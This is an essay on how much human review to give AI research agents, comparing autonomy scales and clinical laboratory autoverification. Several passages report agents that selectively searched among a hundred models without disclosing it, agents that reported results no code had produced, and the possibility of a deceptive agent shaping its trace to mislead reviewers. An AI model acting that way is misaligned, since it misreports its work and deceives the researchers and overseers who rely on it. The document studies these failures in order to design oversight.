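# Matching human review to the autonomy of AI research agents

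## Delegating research to an AI agent and reviewing what it does

A research agent is an AI system that chooses its own next steps in at least one stage of research, such as designing a study, analysing data or writing up the result. Most research agents today are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools that let them run code and search the literature. They can work for minutes or days without anyone typing instructions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses the next action. By that definition, a chatbot is not acting as an agent when a scientist asks it for one regression, reads the result and asks for another, because the scientist is choosing each step.

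*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 600-odd scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 sessions. Data analysis made up 48.1% of research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' report on that study, *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

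### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a political scientist has survey data on attitudes to the welfare state from many countries and several years. She gives an agent the files and asks broadly how immigration affects public support for welfare. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents nearly the same task many times, and the numbers below come from their experiment. The one difference is that their agents started from a fixed question, while the political scientist also lets hers pick the hypothesis. Some existing systems have that freedom. Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) takes an open-ended objective and a dataset and works for up to 12 hours, forming hypotheses as it goes.

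The agent settles on a hypothesis, cleans the data and fits statistical models in ten rounds of ten, looking at the results of each round before starting the next. Then it selects one of the hundred models and writes a report about it. The analysis takes about 15 minutes and costs about $1.68. A human researcher would once have made all of these decisions.

| Step | What the agent decides |
|---|---|
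| Hypothesis | Which of many possible claims about immigration and welfare to test |
| Measures | Whether "immigration" means all foreign-born residents or recent arrivals; which survey questions stand for "support" |
| Cleaning | Which countries and years to keep; what to do about people who skipped a question |
| Model | Which other factors to adjust for; whether to pool all countries or compare each country only with itself over time |
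| Further versions | What to try next, having seen the last result |
| Selection | Which one of the hundred models to report |
| Write-up | How firmly to word the conclusion; how much to say about the other ninety-nine |

Small choices among these can reverse the answer. Miao and colleagues told some agents that they believed immigration erodes support for welfare and told others that they believed the opposite, keeping everything else the same. In the first round, the two groups got almost identical estimates. Later, one agent from each side got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple pooled regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and switched to a model that compares each country with itself, and both choices are defensible. By the final reports, the two groups' estimates of the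 change in welfare support for each percentage point of immigrant share differed by 2 percentage points, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

How much prompting this takes is less clear. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) left their agents a similar list of decisions and found only a modest difference between agents told that the hypothesis was plausible and those told it was implausible. The large shifts came when agents were instructed to look for support. Miao and colleagues' agents may have had more opportunity to drift because they looked at results over ten rounds, but neither study tested this.

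There is some evidence that only a few decisions matter, which would make review easier, but a reviewer still has to know which ones to look for. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on one set of stock-market data and found that a single choice of method could account for nearly all the spread in their estimates. But *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytic decisions recovered from the runs of Bertran and colleagues fell outside the fixed list of categories, and that in one case an unlisted decision changed the conclusion.

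### What review of this run would look like

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Oversight intensity is the amount of oversight, and it has four parts: what share of the work a person reviews, when they review it, how deeply they review it, and whether they can block the result. The phrase "human in the loop" specifies none of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a person who approves a plan sees different information from a person who inspects a finished product.

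**Before the run**, the political scientist can ask for and approve a plan of about a page. This fixes the hypothesis, the measures and the model before she or the agent knows how each choice affects the answer. Reviewing a plan takes little effort, but she cannot catch coding errors before the code is written, and a loose plan leaves the agent most of its freedom. When Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the exact quantity that all agents had to estimate, similar gaps between the opposing groups remained.

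**During the run**, the agent can stop after each round at an approval point, where work halts until a person decides whether it continues. She would then see the agent propose a new model straight after an unwelcome estimate, which the final report will not show her. But she would be interrupted every 90 seconds if the run keeps its pace of ten rounds in 15 minutes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a less disruptive approach, in which the system holds only the action in question and carries on with whatever does not depend on it. The agent could go on tabulating missing answers while it waits for her decision on the model.

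**After the run**, the depth of the review matters most. A reviewer can read only the report. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and an AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 analyses. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, with three experts per analysis, and passed 31 by majority vote. Some of the reports that passed reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and a summary of one model doesn't show how the agent chose it from a hundred.

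Or she can read the trace, which includes the code, the runs, the discarded results and the logged reasoning. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the complete transcripts of 4,946 runs, and 67% passed. Two of the five sets of instructions pushed agents to find support for the hypothesis, and 77% passed under neutral instructions, so the overall figure does not show that traces expose more failures than reports do. Their pilot runs provide a better argument for reading the trace, because some agents confidently reported results that no code had produced. Only a reader who can compare the report with the computation will catch that reliably. The scientists in Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a set of 17 interviews from November 2026, wanted to know which sources an agent had left out and whether it had followed the method they asked for. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*,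 an online research agenda, adds the paths that the agent never explored, which are harder to find even in a full trace.

The power to block a paper is a separate matter. If the political scientist reads the trace before the paper is submitted, and it can't be submitted without her signature, she can prevent an error that the same hours of reading would only let her ask to correct once the paper has gone to a journal.

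Sampling changes the share of analyses that a person reviews. Suppose her institute runs 200 such analyses and a statistician reads the full traces of 20, drawn at random. If each analysis has a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw, and the statistician misses nothing, the chance that the sample contains no flawed analysis is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The sample will therefore probably reveal that there is a problem, but reviewing it will fix very few of the flaws, since about 18 of the 180 unread analyses will also be flawed. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, propose using sampling to detect problems. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the exercise whenever the models change.

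### Bad method, unfinished work and deception

A methodological failure is a flaw in how a result was produced that makes the claim unreliable, even if the report reads well. Failure to finish is easier to notice. If an agent runs out of time or crashes, the political scientist sees at once that there is no report.

Gusev and Bernal Neira give an example of the harder kind. Their agents built a program that computes bounds for optimisation problems and produces certificates that a separate checker can verify. The agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checker had been accepting steps it should have rejected. Of the original bounds, 188 passed a recheck, and a new run certified 203. The agents had finished the task, and nothing suggests they meant to mislead. Nobody has shown any of the original bounds to be false, but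 the certificates did not justify all of them.

Selecting a result from a hundred models belongs in the same category when the report hides the selection. If the hundred were independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95^100, above 99%. The models share the same data, so the true chance is lower, but the risk remains. Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, and agents with opposing beliefs still reported opposing effects. They are reluctant to call the individual analyses flawed, which is fair, because the flaw lies in the search and the failure to report it.

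*Human-Guided Agentic Research* separates "subtle incompetence" from "active subversion", and only the second involves deliberate deception. The distinction matters because a reviewer can use the trace of an agent that made an honest mistake, but a deceptive agent may have shaped its trace to mislead the reviewer. The two can look alike to a reviewer. An invented result is unreliable whether or not the agent meant to deceive, so a reviewer can reject it as a methodological failure and leave the question of intent to a separate inquiry.

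### Autonomy is a permission, capability is a skill

An agent's autonomy is what it may decide, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. In its example, the same agent handles a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at five levels of user involvement. The political scientist can likewise have the model stop after proposing hypotheses or continue through to the report, and its skill at statistics is the same either way.

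People often confuse an agent's capability with the autonomy it is permitted, partly because most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes. Capability should still inform permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a scheme in which an organisation assesses what an agent can do and then decides, on wider grounds, what to allow, which may well be less. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that low autonomy in high-stakes work is often a deliberate choice, made to secure checkpoints and keep certain decisions with people.

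An agent's capability also varies within a single run. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. They found that 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of those drawn from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted and combined the two. The sample is small, but on these results a laboratory might reasonably let Kosmos run regressions without supervision and have a person do the interpretation. A single yes-or-no decision about autonomy would not allow that division. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that rules without gradations hold very different agents to one standard, which will be needlessly strict for some and dangerously loose for others.

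### Why neither full review nor light review works

Reviewing everything uses up the time that delegation saves. Spending two minutes on each of the hundred models would take more than three hours, for a run that took 15 minutes. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes in a few weeks. Checking it all would take about 160 working days at three days each, and they think three days is probably too few. Scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues report saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite the survey's finding that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output.

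Asking people to review more can also make their reviews worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried requests lower the quality of decisions. Approval fatigue resembles automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less than its error rate warrants. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a limit on each reviewer's workload, beyond which the organisation must slow the agents, pause some of them or hire more reviewers.

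Light review can miss errors, and it may be close to current practice. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Some surely checked the rest by other means, which chat logs would not show.

Other agents might be able to do the reviewing. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents found every known error in their material before any person had looked at it. But they did not run a human review for comparison, and they acknowledge that models with similar training tend to miss the same errors. Human judgment is not a firm standard either, since the experts in the study by Miao and colleagues agreed only weakly about which analyses had serious flaws. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual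 or relies on artificial checking tasks, so there is little direct evidence on how much review is enough.

Laboratories and medicine offer precedents because both have had to decide, case by case, when a machine's output can be released without human review. Clinical laboratories release some test results automatically under fixed rules and hold others for a specialist. Decision-support software gives doctors advice that they may refuse. Research laboratories have let machines choose experiments for two decades. Ding and colleagues trace this practice back to the "Robot Scientist", which worked on yeast genetics and whose successors logged their hypotheses in a form that others could audit. These fields can also test the output against a physical sample or a patient, which the political scientist cannot do. Even such tests can fail. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported dozens of new inorganic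 compounds, but its identifications were later questioned.

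## Scales that grade the autonomy of laboratories and agents

Engineers began grading the autonomy of machines well before any laboratory let a machine choose an experiment. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, each dividing the work differently between operator and computer.

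In the version of the scale that later researchers usually cite, the operator does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full list of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects within a set time. From level 7 on, it acts without consulting the operator first. It always reports afterward at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and at level 9 reports only the events it selects. At level 10 the operator has no part in the work.

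The autonomy of a system that does some things alone and others under close direction is hard to capture in a single number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The political scientist with the welfare survey might let her agent gather files and fit models without asking, but decide herself which model to report. Her agent would then have high autonomy in acquiring and analysing information and low autonomy in deciding.

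Neither scheme is a reliable guide to how well people will supervise the resulting system. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to focus less on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of real control rooms and plants face.

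### Laboratory scales

A robot that fills the same 96 wells in the same order every night is highly automated but has no autonomy. In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) reserve "autonomy" for systems that use feedback to choose how they act. They built one to discover dye-like molecules. Its software can add or change steps when a reaction goes wrong, which saves experiments that would be lost under a fixed script. This makes the system less transparent, because the finished workflow may differ substantially from the one the chemist proposed. In that case, whoever approved the original plan did not approve the workflow that the machine carried out.

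In *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) started from a survey of what researchers want. It drew 102 responses in spring 2023, before today's research agents existed. They recruited by email and social media and warn that this may have biased the sample. Only 26% of those who answered the question were comfortable with automating their whole workflow. The rest wanted to keep people in charge of certain tasks, such as generating ideas, designing experiments and interpreting data. Respondents with little experience of automation also wanted a non-automated way to validate the results. Self-described experts cared less about this.

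The team used these answers to build a scale from L0 to L5, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. It covers five kinds of activity: carrying out the physical process, analysing data, interpreting data, making decisions, and passing information between steps. Each level sets a minimum for all five, so the least automated activity limits the overall grade.

- **L0** is a laboratory without automation.
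- **L1** covers isolated pieces. In the team's example, researchers made and tested an oxide that AI had predicted, and the laboratory work was mostly manual apart from one automated instrument.
- **L2** covers larger pieces that people still have to connect. The example is a project to find better ways of charging batteries, in which software did the analysis, interpretation and decision-making, but people loaded the cells and started and stopped the tests.
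- **L3** is a complete workflow that runs by itself, such as a test stand for battery electrolytes that people only have to refill.
- **L4** and **L5** extend this towards full autonomy, with people stepping in only when necessary. Hung and colleagues expect these levels only where staff have a strong interest in autonomy or where automated interpretation is mature enough to trust.

When the paper was written, most laboratories trying to speed up discovery were between L0 and L2, and a few were entering L3. The scale can be applied to an entire discovery programme or to one small process within it, so an L3 grade alone doesn't show how much research the machine is doing.

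Scales like this one suit a laboratory that owns its equipment. Le Houx (2026) argues in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* that they fail at large shared facilities, such as neutron sources, where visiting teams book time on an instrument. An owner can take a microscope out of service for weeks while an agent learns to use it, but a visiting team gets 48 to 96 hours and can't spend them on training. The agent has to work on arrival, so developers must train it beforehand on a "digital twin", a physics-based simulation of the instrument.

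Le Houx's alternative, the BASE scale, also has six levels. At Level 0 people do everything. At Level 1 a script runs a fixed list of commands and carries on even if the sample has fallen apart. A Level 2 system adjusts itself using simple readings, as an autofocus does. At Level 3 the system interprets data as they arrive and looks for features that the user has described, within set limits. Control returns to a person if conditions move outside those limits. A Level 4 system plans a campaign across many samples, and a person can veto significant changes. At Level 5 the system forms hypotheses, tests them and updates its model of the physics without human involvement.

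Level 3 is where step-by-step approval stops being possible. Le Houx requires the whole control loop, from reading the detector to moving the instrument, to take no more than a tenth of the time in which the sample changes:

τ_loop ≤ t_dynamics / 10

Suppose a crack grows at 1 micrometre per second and the team wants to see it in steps of 100 nanometres. The sample changes every 100 milliseconds, so the loop has 10 milliseconds to respond. Sending a single 100-megabyte image over a standard laboratory network takes about 80 milliseconds. A person would be far slower, so any human control has to come earlier, through the limits placed on the agent.

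Le Houx would require an agent to pass a test on a simulated beamline, without causing collisions or losing the beam, before it may control the instrument. A Level 4 agent also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use. Experiments that look for unknown kinds of failure stay at Level 3, with a person validating the results, until the agent's model of the physics is good enough for the agent to distinguish a real anomaly from a hardware quirk. Le Houx considers Level 5 an unacceptable risk at a shared national facility because mistakes are expensive and every user's experiment is different.

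Le Houx also proposes a formula for deciding who pays for damage when ownership is shared. The facility looks up the probability P that its simulator gave to the accident and calculates −ln P. If the result is below a threshold that the facility sets when it commissions the simulator, the user is liable because the agent ignored a warning. If the result is above the threshold, the facility is liable because its simulator was misleading. For example, a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6, which makes the user liable, while one in a million gives about 13.8, which makes the facility liable. Le Houx calls the scheme a theoretical blueprint, so it has no track record.

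### Agent scales

Scales for AI agents are based less on equipment and more on the role of the person who gives the task. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) grades how far people intervene in the scientific process. King, who led the work on the early robot scientists, wants the field to replace several overlapping frameworks with one. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues derive their levels from five questions: who chooses the next action, who judges whether the evidence is good enough, whether the system runs experiments without approval for each step, whether it revises its hypotheses, and whether its traces and human interventions are public.

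| Level | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | King | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Performs only the calculations or searches people request | Assists |
| 1 | Operator: the user plans, and the agent helps on request | Does one bounded task | Searches and codes while a person drives |
| 2 | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over | Links several tasks, with repeated human selection or approval | Completes one stage of research alone |
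| 3 | Consultant: the agent plans and asks for advice | Runs experiments in a loop, within a fixed question | Links several stages, from idea to report |
| 4 | Approver: the agent asks only when blocked or before consequential actions | Sets its own sub-questions within a broad field | Feeds results back into the next step |
| 5 | Observer: the user can read the logs and switch the agent off | Identifies important problems and invents methods | Open-ended; no system qualifies yet |

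The same level number means different things on different scales. A Level 3 agent in the user-role scheme stops to consult someone during the run, while King's Level 3 system chooses and performs its experiments without stopping. A funder who asked for "human review above Level 3" would therefore need to name the scale.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes using these grades in an "autonomy certificate", which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent to a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the evaluation group METR, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after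 a change of tools or environment, since either could change how the agent behaves, though minor updates could go through a faster procedure.

The suggested way of finding an agent's level is less convincing, because it lets skill affect a grade that is supposed to describe design. Evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks without human help and grade it L5 if it reached a chosen success rate. If it fell short, they would add human involvement round by round, starting with approvals and moving on to advice, until it passed. An agent that was built to run alone but often gets things wrong would need help to pass, so it would get a lower autonomy grade than a better agent of the same design. If review were matched to these grades, the unreliable agent would get less review when it needs more.

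### One system on every scale

AI Scientist-v2, a 2025 system, comes up with ideas in machine learning, tests them by running code and writes papers about the results. Ding and colleagues grade it L4 and call its loop "mechanical". Results feed into the next step, but a score or an automated reviewer triggers that step, with no outside test of a scientific hypothesis. The other grades below come from applying each scale's definitions to their description of the system.

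| Scale | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | About 7 of 10 | It acts without approval, and people see the paper afterwards |
| Hung and colleagues | L3 or above, if running code counts as laboratory work | The definition of carrying out a process covers physical experiments, and this system does none |
| Le Houx | 2 or 5 | It reacts to a score, as at Level 2, but gets from idea to result without a person, as at Level 5 |
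| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | L5, or L4 if the laboratory adds a sign-off | The user has no role during the run unless someone creates one |
| King | 3 or 4 | It sets its own questions, but how freely is open to argument |
| Ding and colleagues | L4, mechanical | Results feed back, with no outside check |

The system would rate high on all four of Parasuraman and colleagues' functions. The scales therefore all reflect that nobody makes decisions while the system is running, but their other criteria differ. The BASE scale gives the strangest result, since the system fits either a low level or the top one. Le Houx makes each level depend on the one below, and a system that only optimizes a score does not meet Level 3. But the description of Level 5, read alone, fits the system quite well. On King's scale, it is hard to judge how much freedom the system has. King describes the insights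 of the first AI Scientist as "largely incremental" and tightly bound to the code it started from, which would suggest Level 3, but the second version depends less on a template, which would suggest Level 4.

A physical laboratory can also fit more than one level. Le Houx cites the robotic laboratory A-Lab as a demonstration of Level 5, but it also fits King's description of Level 3, because it worked within a field and a set of actions that people had fixed in advance. Other scientists later questioned A-Lab's identifications, so even the top grade would not have justified skipping checks on them.

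### Whether graders agree

Any rule that ties review to an autonomy level depends on people agreeing on the level. Ding and colleagues tested this agreement on a small sample. One coder graded the systems from the full text of the papers, and a second coder independently graded a random ten of them. The two coders gave the same autonomy level to five of the ten. They agreed on nine when grading which artefacts the developers had released, such as code, prompts and traces. They agreed on six when grading how a system checks that its ideas are new, and also on six when grading whether its developers disclose how they selected results.

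Agreement on five out of ten is poor, because nearly all the systems fall into three levels, L2 to L4, and two people guessing at random among three equally common levels would agree a third of the time.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge the test's weaknesses. With only ten systems, the true rate of agreement on autonomy could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters, and the gap between five and nine agreements could be luck. The second coder also read only the abstracts, which would cause disagreement even on a perfect scale. Oddly, the same coder did very well on artefacts, which abstracts rarely mention, possibly because judging whether code was released takes less interpretation than assigning an autonomy level. ChatBattery, a system that proposes battery materials, shows how fine the distinctions get. Its best candidate was synthesised in a real laboratory, but this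 test came at the end and did not steer the search, so the system's overall grade is L3, though another reader could easily have called it L4.

Ding and colleagues respond by treating the levels as coarse labels, which is fine for organising a survey, but a review rule needs more reliable grades. Suppose an institute requires someone to read the full trace of every L4 run but only a sample of L3 runs. If its graders disagreed as often as these two did, then for up to half of its systems, the amount of checking could depend on who graded them. Developers would also have a reason to argue for the lower grade. The institute could have two people grade each system and use the higher grade, which would be safer but would mean some unnecessary reading. Or it could base the rule on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the agent can start an experiment without approval.

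### Who acts, and how much to review

All of this assumes that a system's level is related to how much review it needs, but the scales cover only some of the four parts of oversight intensity.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale specifies when an operator reviews an action and whether they can block it. At level 5 the operator must approve the action in advance, at level 6 they have a limited time to stop it, and at level 7 they find out afterwards. The approver role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is similar, though the user decides which actions need approval. King's Level 4 includes "review points" that people set, but does not specify their number or what should happen at them. Le Houx sets the strictest requirements, a safety case and a simulated test, but these protect the equipment, and an agent could pass both and still misinterpret the sample.

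None of the scales specifies what share of results someone should check, or how closely. An agent whose user acts as an approver is at L4 whether the user reads the code behind each request or clicks "approve" 40 times in an afternoon. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list rubber-stamping among their open questions. They argue that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so carry similar risks if the approval is a formality.

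The survey by Ding and colleagues provides more direct evidence because they recorded where people enter the process separately from the autonomy level. CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020, is graded L4 and involves people at every step, while LLM-AutoSciLab, also graded L4, runs without them once it starts. Proactive Reviewer, an agent that reviews papers, also runs without people but is graded L2 because it does only one stage of research. In these cases the level mostly reflects how much of the research process the system covers, and the level alone is not enough to work out how much checking goes on.

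King partly intended this. King wants autonomy reported separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk, and points out that a Level 5 system might produce trivial or incorrect work. A laboratory deciding how much to review would need to know at least the system's reliability and risk as well as its level. The level might still help to predict failure, if systems with more autonomy go wrong more often or in ways that are harder to notice, but that needs testing because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

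### One level or a profile

An autonomy profile replaces the single level with a description of the delegation along several dimensions, as Parasuraman and colleagues did with their four functions.

The case for a single level is mostly practical. A head of department can remember it, a funder can write it into a contract, and an inspector can check whether an agent has exceeded it. Autonomy certificates also depend on a single level because they set a maximum. Le Houx hopes that facility directors will order equipment for a stated level instead of asking vaguely for an "autonomous beamline". Hung and colleagues deliberately combined several activities into one dimension. They also found that dividing software tasks such as interpretation into six levels of their own didn't make anything clearer.

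Graders also disagree about profiles, perhaps more often than about single grades. If two graders agreed on each of five dimensions 80% of the time, independently of the other dimensions, they would agree on the whole profile only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). With three grades per dimension, there would also be 243 possible profiles, too many to write a separate rule for each.

A profile with five dimensions and three grades for each has 243 possible combinations, but it needs only 15 entries if each dimension has its own review requirement. Disagreement between graders also affects less of the review than it would with a single level, where one disagreement can change the whole review. If two graders using a profile differ over whether an agent interprets its own results, only the requirement for checking interpretations is in doubt.

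The better argument for profiles is that a single level can hide what a reviewer should look at. In Hung and colleagues' battery project, software did all of the analysis, interpretation and decision-making, which would have met the standard for L3. The project got an L2 because people had to load the cells and switch the tests on and off. That grade is a reasonable description of the laboratory but a misleading guide to review, because loading cells by hand does nothing to catch a bad interpretation. A rule that required only light review at L2 would apply it to a project whose scientific judgements were fully automated. Buying a robot arm to load the cells could then raise the grade, and with it the amount of review, although the scientific decisions would be the same.

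An institute can use a single level for some purposes and a more detailed record for others. A single level works reasonably well as an upper limit, which mainly has to be clear enough that everyone understands it and can see when an agent has exceeded it. Deciding which parts of the work to check takes more detail. For the political scientist's agent, that would mean recording separately who picks the hypothesis, who chooses among the hundred models and who writes the conclusion, so that reviewers can check the decisions she has handed over.

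## How clinical laboratories release test results without human review

Hospital laboratories decide how much review each test result needs. After an analyser measures a blood sample, software applies a fixed list of rules to the result and either sends it straight to the doctor or holds it for a specialist. Laboratories call it autoverification when the rules release a result without human review. The rules usually run in middleware, software that connects the analysers to the laboratory's records system.

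Clinical laboratories release results without human review mainly because they have so many to process. The Mayo Clinic's central laboratory delivers about one result per second, averaged over 24 hours. Its co-director, Darci Block, told a conference that checking results by hand had become tedious enough to cause fatigue and potential errors, as Titus (2022) reported in the pathology magazine *CAP Today*.

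### One potassium result, rule by rule

Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.6 millimoles per litre, up from 4.2 forty days ago. The patient is invented, but the rules below are the ones *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey.

| Rule | What the software checks | The 4.6 result |
|---|---|---|
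| Quality control | Whether the analyser still measures control samples correctly | Controls are fine |
| Instrument flags | Whether the analyser has reported a fault, such as a clot in the sample | No flags |
| Interference | Whether burst red cells, bile pigment or fat could distort this test | Below the limits |
| Measuring range | Whether the value lies within the span the analyser can measure | Yes |
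| Critical value | Whether the value is so dangerous that someone must call the clinician | No |
| Release limits | Whether the value lies in the normal range, typically about 3.5 to 5.1 | Yes |
| Last result | Whether it differs by more than 14.4% from a result in the past 90 days | Up 9.5% |
| Consistency | Whether it fits the patient's other results | Yes |

The software applies all the rules at once and holds any result that breaks one. This result passes, so the software releases it. A result of 5.0 would also be normal, but it would be 19% above the previous result, so the software would send it to a specialist and identify the rule it broke.

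The 14.4% limit is a "reference change value", the size of change that ordinary variation is unlikely to produce:

RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation of the measurement and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both in per cent. The formula includes √2 because both results vary, and 1.96 sets the threshold at 95%. The Croatian guidance on autoverification, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), gives the natural variation of potassium as 3.9%. With that figure, a 14.4% limit corresponds to a measurement variation of about 3.4%. About one in 20 patients whose potassium has not really changed will still have results that exceed the limit.

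The interference rule matters a lot for potassium because red cells contain far more of it than the fluid around them, so a sample with burst cells gives a falsely high value. At the Mayo Clinic, the software then holds only the potassium result, releases the rest of the panel and requests a new sample.

Consistency rules flag combinations of results that suggest a specific problem with the sample. If potassium is above 7 and calcium is very low, the sample probably contains EDTA, an additive from another type of collection tube that adds potassium and binds calcium. High potassium with very low glucose and few burst cells suggests that the tube stood too long, because living cells use up glucose and leak potassium. Potassium values that high fail the release limits anyway, so these two rules hold few additional results and mostly give the specialist a likely explanation.

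The rules are less likely to catch an error that makes an abnormal result look normal. If a patient's true potassium is 3.0 and slight contamination raises it to 4.0, the result may pass every rule, especially if the patient has no recent result to compare it with. Even a recent result may not reveal swapped samples. Rimac and colleagues divide the variation within one person by the variation between people, and recommend comparing a result with the patient's earlier one only for tests where this ratio is low. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has a ratio of 0.27, so another person's value will often stand out. Potassium has a ratio of 0.74, above their guideline of 0.6, so another person's value can easily look like the patient's own.

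### How much laboratories release, and how often they are wrong

*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) describes how a University of Iowa laboratory increased the share of results it released automatically from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The laboratory started with simple rules and added more complex ones. By the end it was automatically releasing most critical values, which the Croatian recommendations advise against. The rules also caught very rare errors, such as an albumin result higher than total protein, which is impossible because albumin is one of the proteins in the total. The usual cause was too little sample or an air bubble.

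*Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results* (Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, 2024) compared the rules' decisions with the opinions of laboratory specialists. This is better evidence of safety than a release rate, which would be 100% at a laboratory that deleted all its rules. Of 246,579 results from 167 kinds of test, 80.66% met the criteria for automatic release. The specialists thought that 45 of those, or about one in 4,400, should have been held. They also disagreed with 2,057 decisions to hold a result, which is about 46 needless holds for every wrong release. That balance is sensible when a hold takes a few minutes of a specialist's time and a wrong release could harm a patient.

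The number of errors such a comparison finds depends on who the experts are. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, had seven people review the same 255 patient reports that their software had passed. The most lenient reviewer would have held 6 of them and the strictest 45, so the apparent error rate ranged from 2.4% to 17.6%. These rates are much higher than Miler and colleagues' rate for single results, partly because each report contained several results. Nobody could rerun the old samples to find out which reviewer was right.

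Experts can also miss an error if the numbers look plausible. When a nurse draws blood near a drip, intravenous fluid can get into the sample and dilute it. The review *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an algorithm that flagged samples with very high glucose and a particular balance of salts. In use, it found only 14 of 43 samples in which the fluid had falsely raised the glucose. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, link this kind of contamination to unnecessary blood transfusions and note that there is no gold-standard way to identify it afterwards. A laboratory therefore can't know how many contaminated results it has released.

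Machine learning may help catch errors that fixed rules miss. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a model that found contaminated samples that routine practice had overlooked. But when errors are rare, many alarms are false. The paper cites an evaluation of models for detecting blood from the wrong patient, in which 1% to 67% of alarms would have been genuine, depending on the alarm threshold.

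Release rates also fall sharply when laboratories release results together. Çinpolat's laboratory automatically verified 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes, because a specialist had to review a tube if any of its results failed. Even a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. The time savings were modest, with the median wait falling from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

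### Testing the rules

Rimac and colleagues recommend testing the rules in two phases. In the first, staff enter invented results to check that the software works as designed. They try values just below, exactly at and just above every limit, then absurd values, missing results and cases that break several rules at once. In the second, specialists review real results and the team compares their decisions with the software's. The team should look most carefully at results that the software passes but the specialists don't.

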